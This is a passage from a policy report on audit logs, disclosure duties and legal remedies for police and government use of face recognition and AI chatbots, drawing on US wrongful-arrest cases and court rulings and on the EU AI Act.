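California closed this gap with Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. When an officer uses AI to write all or part of an official report, the department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail showing who used the software and which footage the software used. The officer must sign the report, which must include a notice that AI helped write it.

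With the footage, the first draft and the final report, an outsider can trace a false sentence to the model or to the officer, which is most of what a court would want. But the law singles out the first draft, so an officer who has the software rewrite the narrative several times could comply by keeping a version very different from the one he finally edited. The law also covers only police reports, so it would not apply to a caseworker who has a model summarize a family's file.

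### What other rules require

Detroit has the most detailed rules on the searches themselves. Its settlement with Robert Williams, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), includes the department's directive on face recognition and blank copies of its forms. Before a search, an examiner writes down who asked for it, which crime police are investigating, what part the person in the picture reasonably seems to have played, and how good the picture is. If the picture is unsuitable, the examiner must refuse the request. Because the examiner judges the picture's quality before seeing any candidates, a striking resemblance cannot sway that judgment.

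If the search produces a lead, another examiner and a supervisor must sign off on it. The report then shows the probe image with and without edits and lists anything that might make the result unreliable, such as poor light or a turned head. It gives the date of the photo that came up and the number and dates of any other photos of that person in the gallery. It also has a space for the number of images the search produced. A last page records any further evidence police found, with boxes for DNA, fingerprints, phone records and witness statements, and two commanders mark the arrest or warrant request as approved or denied.

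This form covers most of the rows in the Dillon table, but it has no space for similarity scores, the other candidates' faces, the software version or evidence against the match. A commander would learn from the form that police had phone records, but perhaps not that those records pointed to another city. The box for witness statements is also a risk, because a hurried detective could tick it based on a lineup alone.

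The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law, requires the logs to record at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input for searches that led to a match, and who verified the results.

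This is a log of what the machine did, and it leaves out most of what went wrong in Jacksonville. It need not include the other candidates, their scores, any edits to the picture or the analyst's reasons. It is also unclear whether there is a "match" when a system returns fifty ranked faces and an analyst rejects them all. If not, police would not have to keep the picture they searched with.

The rule for police who search recorded footage comes closer to a decision record. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police must document each use in the relevant police file and, on request, show that documentation to the authorities that supervise AI products and data protection, leaving out sensitive operational data. They must also send those authorities annual reports, and they may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the output alone. A Coral Springs message would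 be illegal under this rule. The rule's weakness is that a single line could count as documentation.

Neither duty applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but that July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The new *Article 113* postpones them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies need to show that they comply. The duties will apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so they may not cover an official who puts a question to a general chatbot.

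US federal agencies keep records under laws that predate chatbots. The Federal Records Act covers recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that is worth preserving as evidence of its decisions. A prompt used to sort more than a thousand grants easily fits that description. But the National Archives allows agencies to delete transitory and intermediate material once they no longer need it, and the person who typed the prompt will often decide whether it falls into that category.

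### Running the search again

An agency should save the results of a face search because it can reproduce them only for a while. The same picture, put through the same version of the software against the same gallery, should give the same scores. But galleries grow every day, and when a vendor upgrades its algorithm, the agency has to compute new templates for every photo in the gallery. Keeping a dated copy of a gallery the size of Florida's, with 38.5 million images, would be expensive, but keeping the fifty faces that one search returned costs almost nothing.

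If police have kept the probe image, an expert can still compare it with Dillon's photo years later, using any modern algorithm. The comparison gives a useful second opinion on whether the two men look alike, but it does not show what Walters saw in December 2023.

A language model's answers are much harder to reproduce. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers a minute apart. Companies also update their models and retire old versions, and the web pages a model searched may have changed. No one can reliably find out later what answer an official received unless it was saved at the time.

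Failing to reproduce an AI's answer is weak evidence that the AI never gave it. Suppose a model invents a certain football match in one answer out of twenty. An investigator who repeats the officer's prompt ten times has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of never seeing the invented match, so it would be unfair to conclude that the officer made it up. The investigator would need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, even with the same model and the exact prompt.

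Repeating a prompt can also show how much the model's answers vary. If Fox had asked ChatGPT his question about the plastics grant fifty times and received thirty yeses and twenty noes, he would have learned that the answer was close to a coin toss. An agency can run this test before making a decision, while the model is still available. It can also vary the wording slightly to see whether "relates at all to" and "is mainly about" give the same list.

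### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Agencies often let the vendor keep the logs, since it already stores the data and knows how to search it. The agency then depends on the vendor's contract and goodwill, and Draft One's first design shows that a vendor may think its customers are better off without a record. If the agency alone keeps the log, the people it might embarrass control it. Detroit's directive says that only authorized members may modify or purge face recognition information. This protects the log from outsiders and most officers, but not from those members.

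The best arrangement is probably for the software to keep an automatic log and for the analyst to put a copy of the output in the case file on the day of the search. If someone later alters one record, the two will no longer match. This does not help when an official uses a private account on a public chatbot, as someone might do to avoid the agency's log.

Minimum retention periods can be too short for wrongful arrest cases. Detroit requires that an audit trail of searches be kept for at least one year. For the EU, BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, gives six months as the minimum for organizations that use a high-risk system. Police arrested Dillon eight months after the search that named him, so a log kept for only six months could have been deleted before he knew he needed it. More than fifteen months passed between the bank's memo and Williams's arrest,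 so even a log kept for a year might have been deleted by then.

Detroit's settlement shows the value of keeping logs longer. It required police to audit every case up to August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face recognition lead, and to tell the prosecutor about any that lacked independent evidence. The auditors could do this only because the department's intelligence unit had kept a log of requests since February 2017. The one-year minimum would have let the department delete nearly all of that log. A sensible rule would keep the record at least as long as the case file, and in a criminal case for as long as anyone can challenge the conviction.

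### Whether anyone reads it

Even a complete log protects people only if someone reads it. For its 2024 report, the Post asked more than 100 police departments for records and obtained them from 30, covering more than 1,000 investigations. In many of those cases, its reporters may have been the first outsiders to compare the search records with what police had told the court.

In Detroit, the two examiners, the supervisor and the two commanders are not the only readers. The department must also report every week to the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees it. The report gives the number of searches, the crimes involved, and how many searches did and did not produce a lead. Records usually leave out the searches without a lead, but including them lets the board notice if examiners suddenly begin to find a lead every time. The department also treats any violation of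 the directive as major misconduct, punishable by dismissal.

Still, most of these readers work for the police, and the weekly figures don't show how many leads were wrong. The settlement does not require the department to publish the results of its audit. An independent reviewer who drew twenty records at random each year, checked the matches and followed each case to its end would learn more than the board can from weekly totals.

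Reading the records regularly matters even more with language models, because a bad prompt can spoil hundreds of decisions in an afternoon. Someone who had read the first ten of Fox's "DEI Rationales" alongside his prompt could have seen that the prompt was flawed.

### Objections

The most common complaint about records is that they take too much time, and Detroit's experience gives it some support. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports nine searches in 2025, down 91 percent from 2023, which implies about a hundred that year. Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* gives 28 for 2024. Detectives may have searched less because of the forms, the ban on building a lineup from a match alone, the threat of dismissal, or three lawsuits over mistaken arrests, and the figures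 don't show how much each mattered. Victoria Camille, a member of the police board, welcomed the decline and said the software should be reserved for "a last resort". But the decline did harm if some of the missing searches would have found a murderer, and nobody has measured that.

The software can greatly reduce the work of keeping records by automatically saving the time, user, version, settings, gallery and all the scores. People need to write only the purpose of the search, the reasons for their choice and the evidence against it. For an arrest, that is little work compared with writing the affidavit.

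A full record is unnecessary when an official asks a chatbot to shorten an email, but officials often do not know in advance which answers they will use. An agency could log everything automatically and delete most of it after a few months, but require a full record as soon as an output enters an official document or affects a particular person. In the West Midlands, this requirement would have applied when an officer pasted the West Ham match into a report.

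Privacy is a more serious objection than burden. A full candidate list links dozens or hundreds of innocent people to a crime because of how they look, and a police force that stores thousands of these lists has a database of people it once nearly suspected. Deleting the lists sooner would protect those people, but it would also destroy the evidence that someone in Dillon's position needs. An agency can ease this conflict, though not remove it, by sealing each list, forbidding searches across lists, and opening a list only for a review, a defendant or a court. Chat logs raise a similar problem when staff paste in a benefit claimant's medical history, and there the better remedy is to keep such details out of the prompt.

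Officials also need some room to think in private. Governments protect internal discussion so that staff can raise bad ideas and drop them, and a civil servant may be less willing to test an argument on a chatbot if an opponent could read the exchange later. This concern has some force for exploratory questions, which the short retention period above would mostly cover. It is much weaker for an output that became the stated reason for a decision, such as the ChatGPT answers Fox copied into a column headed "DEI Rationale". An agency can also keep a record and argue later about who may see it, but it can't produce a record it didn't keep.

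A police report should name any tool that brought a person into the case, because a mistake by that tool carries through everything police do afterwards. Some police object to singling out face recognition. Officers in Pflugerville, Texas, used it to identify a man in a theft from a cosmetics store, and wrote that they had learned his name from "investigative databases". Jessica Taylor, a spokeswoman for the city, told the Post that detectives use many tools and that it is "not protocol to list each of those" in a report. That is reasonable for most tools, such as a website used to find a phone number. If a detective already has a man's name and uses face recognition only to find his Instagram page, a line in the log is enough.

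## Telling judges, defendants and the public

Miami police began keeping detailed logs of their face searches in 2020. Four years later, The Washington Post compared those logs with court files. The department had run 2,500 searches, and the cases involved had led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about one in sixteen of the people arrested had learned that police had used the software.

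Lawyers on both sides were also uninformed. Katherine Fernandez Rundle, the county's top prosecutor, said police had not told her office about the software in the vast majority of cases. Carlos Martinez, the chief public defender, did not know how many of his clients the software had identified until the Post showed him a list. In January 2024 Armando Aguilar, an assistant police chief, told a congressional panel that Miami's police department was the first to be "completely transparent about" face recognition. That July he acknowledged that officers may not always have told prosecutors they had used it.

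The logs did not help these defendants while their cases were open. Nobody knows whether any of the 186 was innocent, and police ran some of the searches only to find a known suspect's social media accounts. But a log exposes a false match only if somebody checks it against the facts of the case. The accused and their lawyers had the strongest reason to do that, but they did not know there was anything to check. Under *Brady*, prosecutors are responsible for favorable evidence that the police hold, even if the police never mention it, so Rundle's office could have broken the rule without knowing.

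After seeing the findings, Miami police promised to give prosecutors all information about past and future searches and to train officers to mention the software in incident reports. Prosecutors will still decide what to tell defendants, although they have the most to lose from disclosure.

### What officers wrote instead

Miami was one of many departments the Post investigated. Over six months, its reporters requested records from more than 100 departments that had publicly acknowledged using face recognition. More than 40 gave some data, and 30 of these, in 15 states, also supplied arrest reports and warrants. The reporters then searched the court files of more than 1,000 cases for any mention of the software and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached did not know that police had used it.

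The Post could not reach everyone, so it may have missed some defendants who found out privately. But it also relied on departments willing to share their files, and those that refused were probably no more open with defendants.

Some police reports said only that officers had identified a suspect "through investigative means". Others gave a different explanation. In Evansville, Indiana, police wrote that they had recognized a man by his tattooed arms, long hair and old booking photos. That may be true, but internal records show that face recognition had helped to identify him.

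The most misleading wording came from a Louisiana detective, who swore that he had been "advised by a credible source" to look at Randal Reid, the Georgia man whom police arrested in 2022. The source was face recognition software run on a crime scene photo. A judge reading "credible source" would naturally imagine a person who knew something about the crime, and would have no reason to ask about the quality of a photo.

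Reid learned about the face recognition software from his lawyer, days into a six-day stay in jail. The case ended after the lawyer pointed out that Reid, unlike the thief, has a mole on his face. Other wrongly arrested defendants learned about the software by luck, when an officer remarked that "the computer" had found them.

### The judge who signs the warrant

A murder case in Cleveland shows how hard it is to decide afterwards whether police misled a judge. The facts come mostly from the Ohio Court of Appeals' decision in *State v. Tolbert* (2025). On February 14, 2024, street cameras recorded a man in dark Adidas clothes shooting another man in the back and later running toward an apartment building. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and gait leave the area of the building and go to a store.

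The detectives sent stills from the store's cameras to a regional police intelligence office called the Fusion Center, which searched them with Clearview AI. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the search returned at least eight photos, of several people. In its email, the Fusion Center called Qeyeon Tolbert a "likely match" based on "similar facial features". Tolbert was on parole, and police believed he was living in Apartment 1 of the same building.

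Detective Michael Legg then asked a judge for a warrant to search the apartment. His affidavit said that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" of the suspect. It did not mention face recognition, the other candidates or the word "likely". The judge signed the warrant that day, and the search turned up a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit. The dispute is about what the judge was entitled to know. Nothing in the case suggests that the software picked the wrong man.

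The disclaimer on the Fusion Center's report said that the results were only investigative leads, which the detective had to verify independently. It also told him not to share the report outside his agency, and said the results were "not intended or permitted to be used" as evidence in court or in "any court filing". A detective could take this as an instruction to leave the software out of the affidavit. Clearview's contracts with several police departments contain similar language, according to the Post. Vendors that want police to treat their products with caution should not discourage them from telling judges about the software.

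Tolbert's lawyers asked the court to throw out the evidence under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), which set the Supreme Court's test for dishonest affidavits. Courts presume that an affidavit is truthful. To get a hearing, a defendant must make a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the finding of probable cause depended on it. At the hearing, he must prove that the officer lied or was reckless. If he does, the court strikes out the false statement and decides whether the rest of the affidavit still establishes probable cause. If it does not, the warrant is void and prosecutors cannot use what the search found.

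Ohio's courts also apply this test to omissions, which count as false statements if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly ignored the risk of doing so. The defendant must also show that the missing fact would have defeated probable cause, so the court in effect rereads the affidavit with that fact added.

This test works badly for AI advice. Reckless disregard means that the officer had serious doubts about what he swore. An officer with severe automation bias has no doubts, so the more he trusts the software, the harder it is to show that he was reckless. To meet the test, the defendant must also know what the affidavit left out. Tolbert's lawyers could make their argument because the prosecutor's office gave them the search results. One of them told News 5 Cleveland, in *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, that he found the disclaimer that way.

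Ohio has a second rule that fits face recognition better. In *State v. Castagnola* (2015), a detective knew that a suspect had looked up somebody's address and assumed the suspect had used his computer to do it. The affidavit presented this guess as a fact, and the Ohio Supreme Court threw out what police found on the computer. Officers may draw ordinary inferences, but must show the judge the basis for significant ones. An inference is more significant if it bears directly on the judge's question and if the reasoning behind it is long or complicated. A judge can apply this rule without deciding what the officer believed. Going from eight photos to "an identification" seems to meet both conditions, since it depends on the picture, the gallery, the algorithm and the analyst's choice.

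The trial judge suppressed the evidence on January 9, 2025. He compared the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant and said that a judge who had known the information was "admittedly unreliable" would have seen a red flag. But he did not go through the steps of either test. In February the appeals court refused to order him to set out his findings, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Court Won’t Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence*, 2025). In September the same court reversed his decision because the findings were missing, and sent the case back without deciding whether the affidavit was misleading.

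The trial court suppressed the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed again. That second appeal was still undecided in April 2026, more than two years after the search, when the ACLU and other groups filed their brief.

The ACLU overstates its case when it argues that the affidavit contained no independent evidence to support the match. Before anybody ran a face search, the detectives had already traced the shooter toward the building and seen a man who looked like him leave the area. If the court strikes out the sentence about the identification, the affidavit still describes that man going in and out of the front entrance. But it would no longer include his name or the parole record that tied him to Apartment 1, and the court has to decide whether a judge could have approved a search of that apartment without them.

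If the court instead adds the missing facts, the affidavit would say that a face search of a store video returned several people, that an analyst thought one of them was a likely match, and that this man's parole address was in the building the detectives were already watching. Many judges would have signed that warrant. The police would have lost very little by including those facts, and their vague affidavit has put the murder evidence at risk for two years.

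Dillon's warrant showed that merely mentioning face recognition is not enough. To weigh a search result, a judge needs to know how good the picture was, how many candidates the search returned, where the suspect ranked among them, and that the result is only a lead. The affidavit should also include any evidence that points away from the suspect. An agency that has kept proper records can fit all of this in a paragraph.

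### What the accused can find out

On the day after Thanksgiving in 2019, a gunman robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with his pistol and took $8,950. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that a state police investigator ran a search with security camera images, found no match, and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department. A detective there took new stills from the footage, searched his department's gallery, and reported Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

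Two store employees then picked Arteaga from a set of photos, though one of them had not been at the store during the robbery. Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey and had spent that day with relatives in Westchester County, New York. The friend of his aunt who could have confirmed this died of COVID-19. Arteaga waited in jail for trial.

Arteaga's lawyer asked for thirteen items about the face recognition search, from the name of the software to its source code. The trial judge refused in May 2022. In June 2023 an appeals court ruled in *State v. Arteaga* that he was entitled to all thirteen. The judges reasoned that face recognition was so new that nobody, including them, could tell whether the information would help clear him until his lawyer had seen it.

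The New York police, who had run the search, still declined to give Arteaga the details, and a New Jersey court had no power to make them. Prosecutors reduced the charges. By then Arteaga had been in jail for nearly four years, and he pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery so that he could go home to his children. He maintains that he is innocent, and he may be, but his plea makes it unlikely that a court will ever examine the search. He does not appear on the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests.

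The ruling applied to other defendants in the state, but they had trouble using it. Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office told New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors kept saying they had no information about the technology, and that some told defense lawyers to subpoena it themselves. The ruling may have helped at least one defendant. Arteaga recalls a stranger in a courthouse cell hugging him and saying he was going home because of Arteaga's case.

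The New Jersey Supreme Court took up the question in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched video recorded about two blocks away, recognized a man he knew as "Fat Daddy", and gave police the man's Instagram username. An officer ran the Instagram profile picture through face recognition and wrote that it had "revealed a positive match" for Tybear Miles.

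The defense later received four pages of results, apparently from two searches. Miles ranked eighth out of ten in one, and five pictures of him took the first five places in the other. The officer's "positive match" might be a fair account of the search he topped but a very poor account of the other.

The court unanimously rejected the idea that every defendant should get the same thirteen items, and said that what a defendant gets depends on the case. But it also said that a fair trial will usually require at least basic information about the software and how police used it. The table shows what happened to the items in Arteaga's request.

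| What Arteaga's lawyer asked for | What prosecutors owe Miles |
|---|---|
| Name, maker, version and year of the software | Required |
| Error rates and results in NIST's tests | Required, including public documents about error rates |
| The original probe image and all edited copies | Required |
| The matching photo and the candidate list, with ranks and scores | Required; prosecutors had already handed over part of it |
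| The analyst's report, name and training | Required |
| The size, sources and rules of the gallery | Information about the database required, but the court did not spell out how much |
| The facial features the software measures and their weights | Not discussed separately; withheld for now if proprietary |
| Source code | Withheld unless Miles can show a particular need for it |

The table's last row matters less than it might seem, because a neural network's source code does little to explain why two particular faces scored high. Lawyers would learn more by running the same software on the same probe image, or on similar pictures of people whose identity they know. The candidate list is also more useful to most defendants than the code. The Post describes an Ohio assault case in which a Clearview search returned a picture of the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon of a Black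 man. Clearview replied that the first two results showed the attacker, who later pleaded guilty. A defense lawyer who saw the whole list could have weighed all of these results.

The problem that defeated Arteaga remains. In the Miles case, the New Jersey State Police said they had no record of a request. The officer had used a system belonging to a joint drug task force of federal, state, county and local agencies from New Jersey and New York. Dillon Reisman, a lawyer for the ACLU of New Jersey, told New Jersey Monitor that he still did not know which agency was responsible for the system (the story also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Top court orders disclosures in N.J. cops’ use of facial recognition technology*, 2026). The court left the trial judge to find a remedy if prosecutors cannot produce the information.

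The ruling's effect will depend on what judges do when prosecutors cannot explain a face recognition search. A New Jersey judge cannot order the New York police to open their files, but can stop New Jersey's prosecutors from using an identification that came from such a search. Detectives would then have a reason to send their pictures only to agencies that will share the details. If the only consequence is another delay, it falls on the defendant, who may be in jail.

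### Disclosure laws and compliance

Several states require disclosure by law. In Washington and Colorado, agencies must tell criminal defendants in good time before trial that they used face recognition on them. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2024, also requires prosecutors to name the software police used and the databases they searched, and to hand over the results that led to further investigation. Those results may still leave out the candidates an analyst rejected, who are the people a defendant would most want to know about.

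These laws are better than a report that mentions "investigative means", but they help only late in a case. A deadline tied to the trial doesn't help the judge who signs the warrant, or a person who sits in jail for months before prosecutors drop the case. The charges against Dillon lasted two months and never came near a trial. Defendants may also plead guilty before the deadline. Prosecutors could easily tell the defense about a search at the first court appearance, when a judge decides whether to hold the accused in jail, because by then police already know how they found him.

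The laws may also miss searches that somebody other than the agency ran, such as the anonymous one that led to Kimberlee Williams. A duty to disclose an agency's own searches would probably not cover it, although it mattered just as much to her arrest as a search by the agency would have.

Very little is known about whether police follow disclosure rules. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use of face recognition since the state's law passed in 2022. That is encouraging, but Arvada is only one department, and it was willing to open its files. The Post found that police in places with transparency rules generally either used the technology little or did not disclose using it.

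A duty to disclose is unusually hard to enforce because a defendant who hears nothing can't tell whether police broke the rule or never ran a search. Somebody else has to check, as the Post's reporters did when they compared Miami's search logs with arrest and court records and gave the public defender a list of his clients. A police department could send the public defender such a list every month with very little work. An officer who wrote "investigative means" would then know that a defense lawyer was going to see the search anyway.

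### The case for keeping quiet

Some of the reasons police and prosecutors give for not disclosing searches are better than others. A few departments told the Post that they need not tell the accused about a computer match because they never arrest anyone on a match alone. On this view a match is like an anonymous tip. It points police toward somebody, and the evidence they then collect has to justify an arrest without it.

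Comparing a face search to an anonymous tip does not justify leaving the search out of an affidavit. An officer who relies on an anonymous tip in an affidavit normally says that it was anonymous, so that the judge can ask how the source knew and whether there is any reason to believe it. Police withhold the caller's name but disclose that somebody called. The trial judge in Tolbert's case made the same comparison and drew the opposite conclusion from the police. A photo lineup is also usually a useful check after a tip, but it may not be after a face search.

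The argument for keeping police methods secret is stronger in some investigations than in others. Telling a suspect about a search while police are still watching him could ruin the case, but waiting until his arrest would solve that. After the arrest there is little left to protect, because criminals already know that police have face recognition, and learning that police used it on one security video doesn't help them avoid it. Software also doesn't need the protection given to an informant, who may be killed if his name comes out. Vendors do have trade secrets, and some require police to sign confidentiality agreements, but the New Jersey Supreme Court's distinction between basic information and source code deals with most of that concern.

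Prosecutors rely most on the argument that they will not use the match at trial. The State of New Jersey argued in its *Appellant’s Supplemental Brief* that the technology was "not relevant" to the case against Miles and therefore not subject to disclosure. The state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), wrote that the technology had played "only a minimal role". The facts of this case support these claims better than those of most cases would. The informant had named Miles's former girlfriend and given police her address, so detectives could have found him without the software. His sister and the former girlfriend, who know his face well, also identified him in video from before the shooting, and their evidence does not depend on how the software ranked him.

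The court still ordered disclosure, for reasons that apply to many other cases. No witness identified Miles as the shooter, and the informant confirmed who "Fat Daddy" was by looking at a mugshot after the search. Knowing how police got to Miles could help his lawyers question that identification, challenge the quality of the investigation, or argue that someone else on the candidate list might be the man. A jury may reject all of this, but prosecutors cannot decide by themselves that evidence is useless to the defense, especially when they have not obtained it.

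Even New Jersey's attorney general, who sided with the prosecutors on source code, conceded that it was prudent to disclose which picture police searched with, which matches came back and the general context. A spokesman for the office later welcomed the ruling. Few in the state now seriously oppose disclosing these basics, and the remaining argument is about how much more a defendant can have.

Keeping the match out of the trial also matters less than it sounds, because most criminal cases in the United States end in a plea. A defendant deciding whether to accept a deal has to guess how strong the evidence is. A case in which two witnesses picked him from a lineup looks very strong, but if he knows that police built the lineup around a face search, it looks weaker and he may decide to fight.

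Disclosing a face recognition search lets defendants challenge the technology's reliability in court. Cassie Granos, a public defender in Minnesota, told the Post that police probably want to avoid such litigation. One of her colleagues had persuaded a judge to exclude a search result because the software did not "consistently produce accurate results". That ruling is reasonable for many police searches, but too sweeping for a modern algorithm used with a good photograph and a strict threshold. Police with such a system would do better to show the court its test results than to hide it, since judges will otherwise learn about the technology mainly from cases where it failed.

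### What the public can look up

Disclosure in court helps one defendant at a time, but voters and lawmakers also need to know which agencies use an AI advisor, what they use it for, and how often it is wrong. In New Jersey they cannot find this out. The state has around 500 police agencies, according to a New Jersey Monitor story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, and little is known about which of them run face recognition searches. In 2024 the attorney general's office did not track how many agencies used the technology. The office began asking for public comment on a face recognition policy in February 2022, but the state still had no policy in June 2026.

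The federal inventory of AI systems is the closest thing the United States has to a public register, but it covers only federal agencies, so it leaves out the thousands of state and local departments that use face recognition. Federal agencies may also withhold sensitive law enforcement information, and national security systems are exempt. A reader can learn that a federal agency has a face search program, but not how many innocent people its leads have pointed to.

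The United Kingdom uses a more detailed form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government departments must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record explains what the tool does, how staff use its output and what risks the department has considered. Departments were slow to publish their first records. Local police forces may publish records but do not have to.

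Even a binding rule would not have revealed what happened in Birmingham, because an agency can only register tools it knows about, and the chief constable did not know his officers were using Copilot. The American inventory would probably not have shown Fox's use of ChatGPT either.

The European Union's AI Act combines a public register with individual notice. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database that anyone can read. But entries for police, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the European Commission and national regulators can see. Some secrecy makes sense for a system that catches smugglers at a border, but the restricted section also hides the mere fact that a police force owns face recognition software, where secrecy is less justified.

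Article 26 of the Act requires organizations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. For police work, the Act defers to an older data protection directive, which lets countries delay or withhold notice to protect an investigation. The EU has postponed the duty to notify, along with other provisions, to December 2027. The duty covers only the areas that the Act lists, such as access to public benefits, so a museum that lost a grant after an official consulted a chatbot might not be told.

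Neither a register nor a notice can replace the other. If Florida had published a full description of FACES, Dillon could have read it and still not known why police were calling him. Sending a notice to every person arrested after a search would not have shown the public how many searches there were. Most people will never read a register, but reporters and defense lawyers, who discovered most of the known cases, will. A list of which departments to ask would have shortened the Post's six months of reporting.

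Notices can also become useless through overuse. An agency that wants to avoid trouble can add a line to every letter saying that it may have used AI, which would be true but wouldn't help the people who receive it. Seeing the question Fox asked ChatGPT about their project, and its answer, would have been more useful to the scholars who lost their humanities grants. Someone who had digitized old Boston Pops recordings, for example, would have known how to reply.

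## Challenging a decision and getting it corrected

Someone wrongly singled out by an AI system needs to learn that AI was involved, get the record of its output, find an expert who can explain that record, reach an official with the power to reverse the decision, and get compensation. Nearly all the people in the known arrest cases eventually had their charges dropped, but usually because of an alibi or an obvious physical difference. Very few got a court to examine the face search itself.

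### Clearing an innocent person's name

Most people cannot challenge the use of face recognition because they never learn that police used it. They may still prove they were somewhere else, as Osorio did when he showed he had not been at the bank. But as the ACLU told the court in Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit, people who never learn the cause of their arrest may be unable to sue over it.

Others learn about the search but can't get the record. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives found through FACES in 2015, did not get enough evidence before his trial to challenge the system, according to the ACLU. A Florida appeals court upheld his conviction in 2018, reasoning that he could not show that the other faces the software had returned resembled him, and so could not show that seeing them would have helped his defense. He had little way to show this because nobody had given him the pictures.

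A civil lawsuit gives the plaintiff access to more records, but they may not explain the decision. In Woodruff's case, the Detroit search returned 73 candidates. An examiner narrowed them down to Woodruff, and an analyst and a manager approved his choice. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Judith Levy found no evidence of how the examiner had made that choice. The detective's expert witness described the examiner's FBI-sponsored training, but not how he had settled on Woodruff.

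Expert help is expensive, and few people arrested for an ordinary theft can get it. The ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic represented Robert Williams, and he had one expert report on face recognition and another from a psychologist who studies lineups. His settlement is the largest known and the only one known to have changed police rules in detail.

Woodruff's arrest shows how hard it can be to reach someone with the power to stop a case. Police arrested her on the morning of February 16, 2023. The detective, LaShauntia Oliver, saw at once that she was the wrong woman. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and had a large rose tattoo on her arm, while the carjacking suspect in the gas station video was not pregnant and had no visible tattoo.

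By Oliver's account, she called a superior, who told her to keep the interview short and ask about an alibi. She believed she could not disregard a valid warrant. She tried to reach the prosecutor's office, but nobody was available. At the court hearing that day, she told the magistrate that police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant, and released Woodruff on a $100,000 personal bond, which required no payment up front. Woodruff, who had felt contractions in her cell, went to the hospital.

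The next morning Oliver, the detective in charge, told the prosecutor who had approved the warrant about the mistake, and the prosecutor said he would "update the case". Ten days later, a different prosecutor told the court that he had no information about a mistake. The charges lasted until March 7, nineteen days after Oliver had realized that Woodruff was innocent. In the meantime, Oliver applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records without telling the judge about the pregnancy or the tattoo.

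Police could fix this with a simple rule that an on-call prosecutor must decide the same day whether to drop a case once the lead detective and a supervisor agree that they have arrested the wrong person. Dillon had a similar problem before his arrest, when neither of the police departments he phoned took him seriously.

A mistake is also harder to undo once other agencies have copied it. In Randal Reid's case, a detective in Baton Rouge used the Jefferson Parish sheriff's office's identification to get a second warrant for a similar theft. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, the sheriff's office had also obtained and recalled warrants against two other people for the first theft. The same judge signed all of them on the word of "a credible source". An agency that withdraws an identification therefore has to tell everyone who received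 it.

Dropping the charges doesn't remove them from the files. "Nick", the Florida father whom Jacksonville officers wrongly identified, got a judge to order his case expunged, but according to Payne, a police report remained after the order. The case had cost him $45,000, and a court had ordered him separated from his daughter. Dillon's mugshot stayed online long after prosecutors dropped his case, and people still approach him in public to ask about it. The ACLU says no agency has apologized to him. Jacksonville Beach promoted O'Connell to corporal less than six weeks after the charges were dropped.

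### What the lawsuits have won

Wrongful arrest suits in the United States mostly rely on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. The table shows how far the main face recognition suits have got.

| Plaintiff | Arrest | Result | Time from arrest to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | February 2019 | Settled by December 2024 | Under six years |
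| Michael Oliver | July 2019 | $110,000 settlement, August 2024 | Five years |
| Robert Williams | January 2020 | $300,000 and new police rules, June 2024 | Nearly four and a half years |
| Randal Reid | November 2022 | $200,000 settlement, May 2025 | Two and a half years |
| Porcha Woodruff | February 2023 | Lost, August 2025 | Two and a half years |
| Jason Killinger | September 2023 | Pending in October 2026 | – |
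| Alain Vizcay Osorio | 2024 | Survived a motion to dismiss, November 2026 | – |
| Robert Dillon | August 2024 | Filed June 2026 | – |
| Angela Lipps | July 2025 | Suing for $10 million, November 2026 | – |

The figure for Oliver, who is not related to the detective, comes from Kamani (2026), in *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, and the amount in Lipps's suit against the city of Fargo comes from CaraComp. People who spent longer in jail did not always get more money. Williams got $300,000 after about thirty hours in jail, while Reid got $200,000 after six days. Publicity, the quality of the lawyers and the evidence against the police probably mattered more than time in jail.

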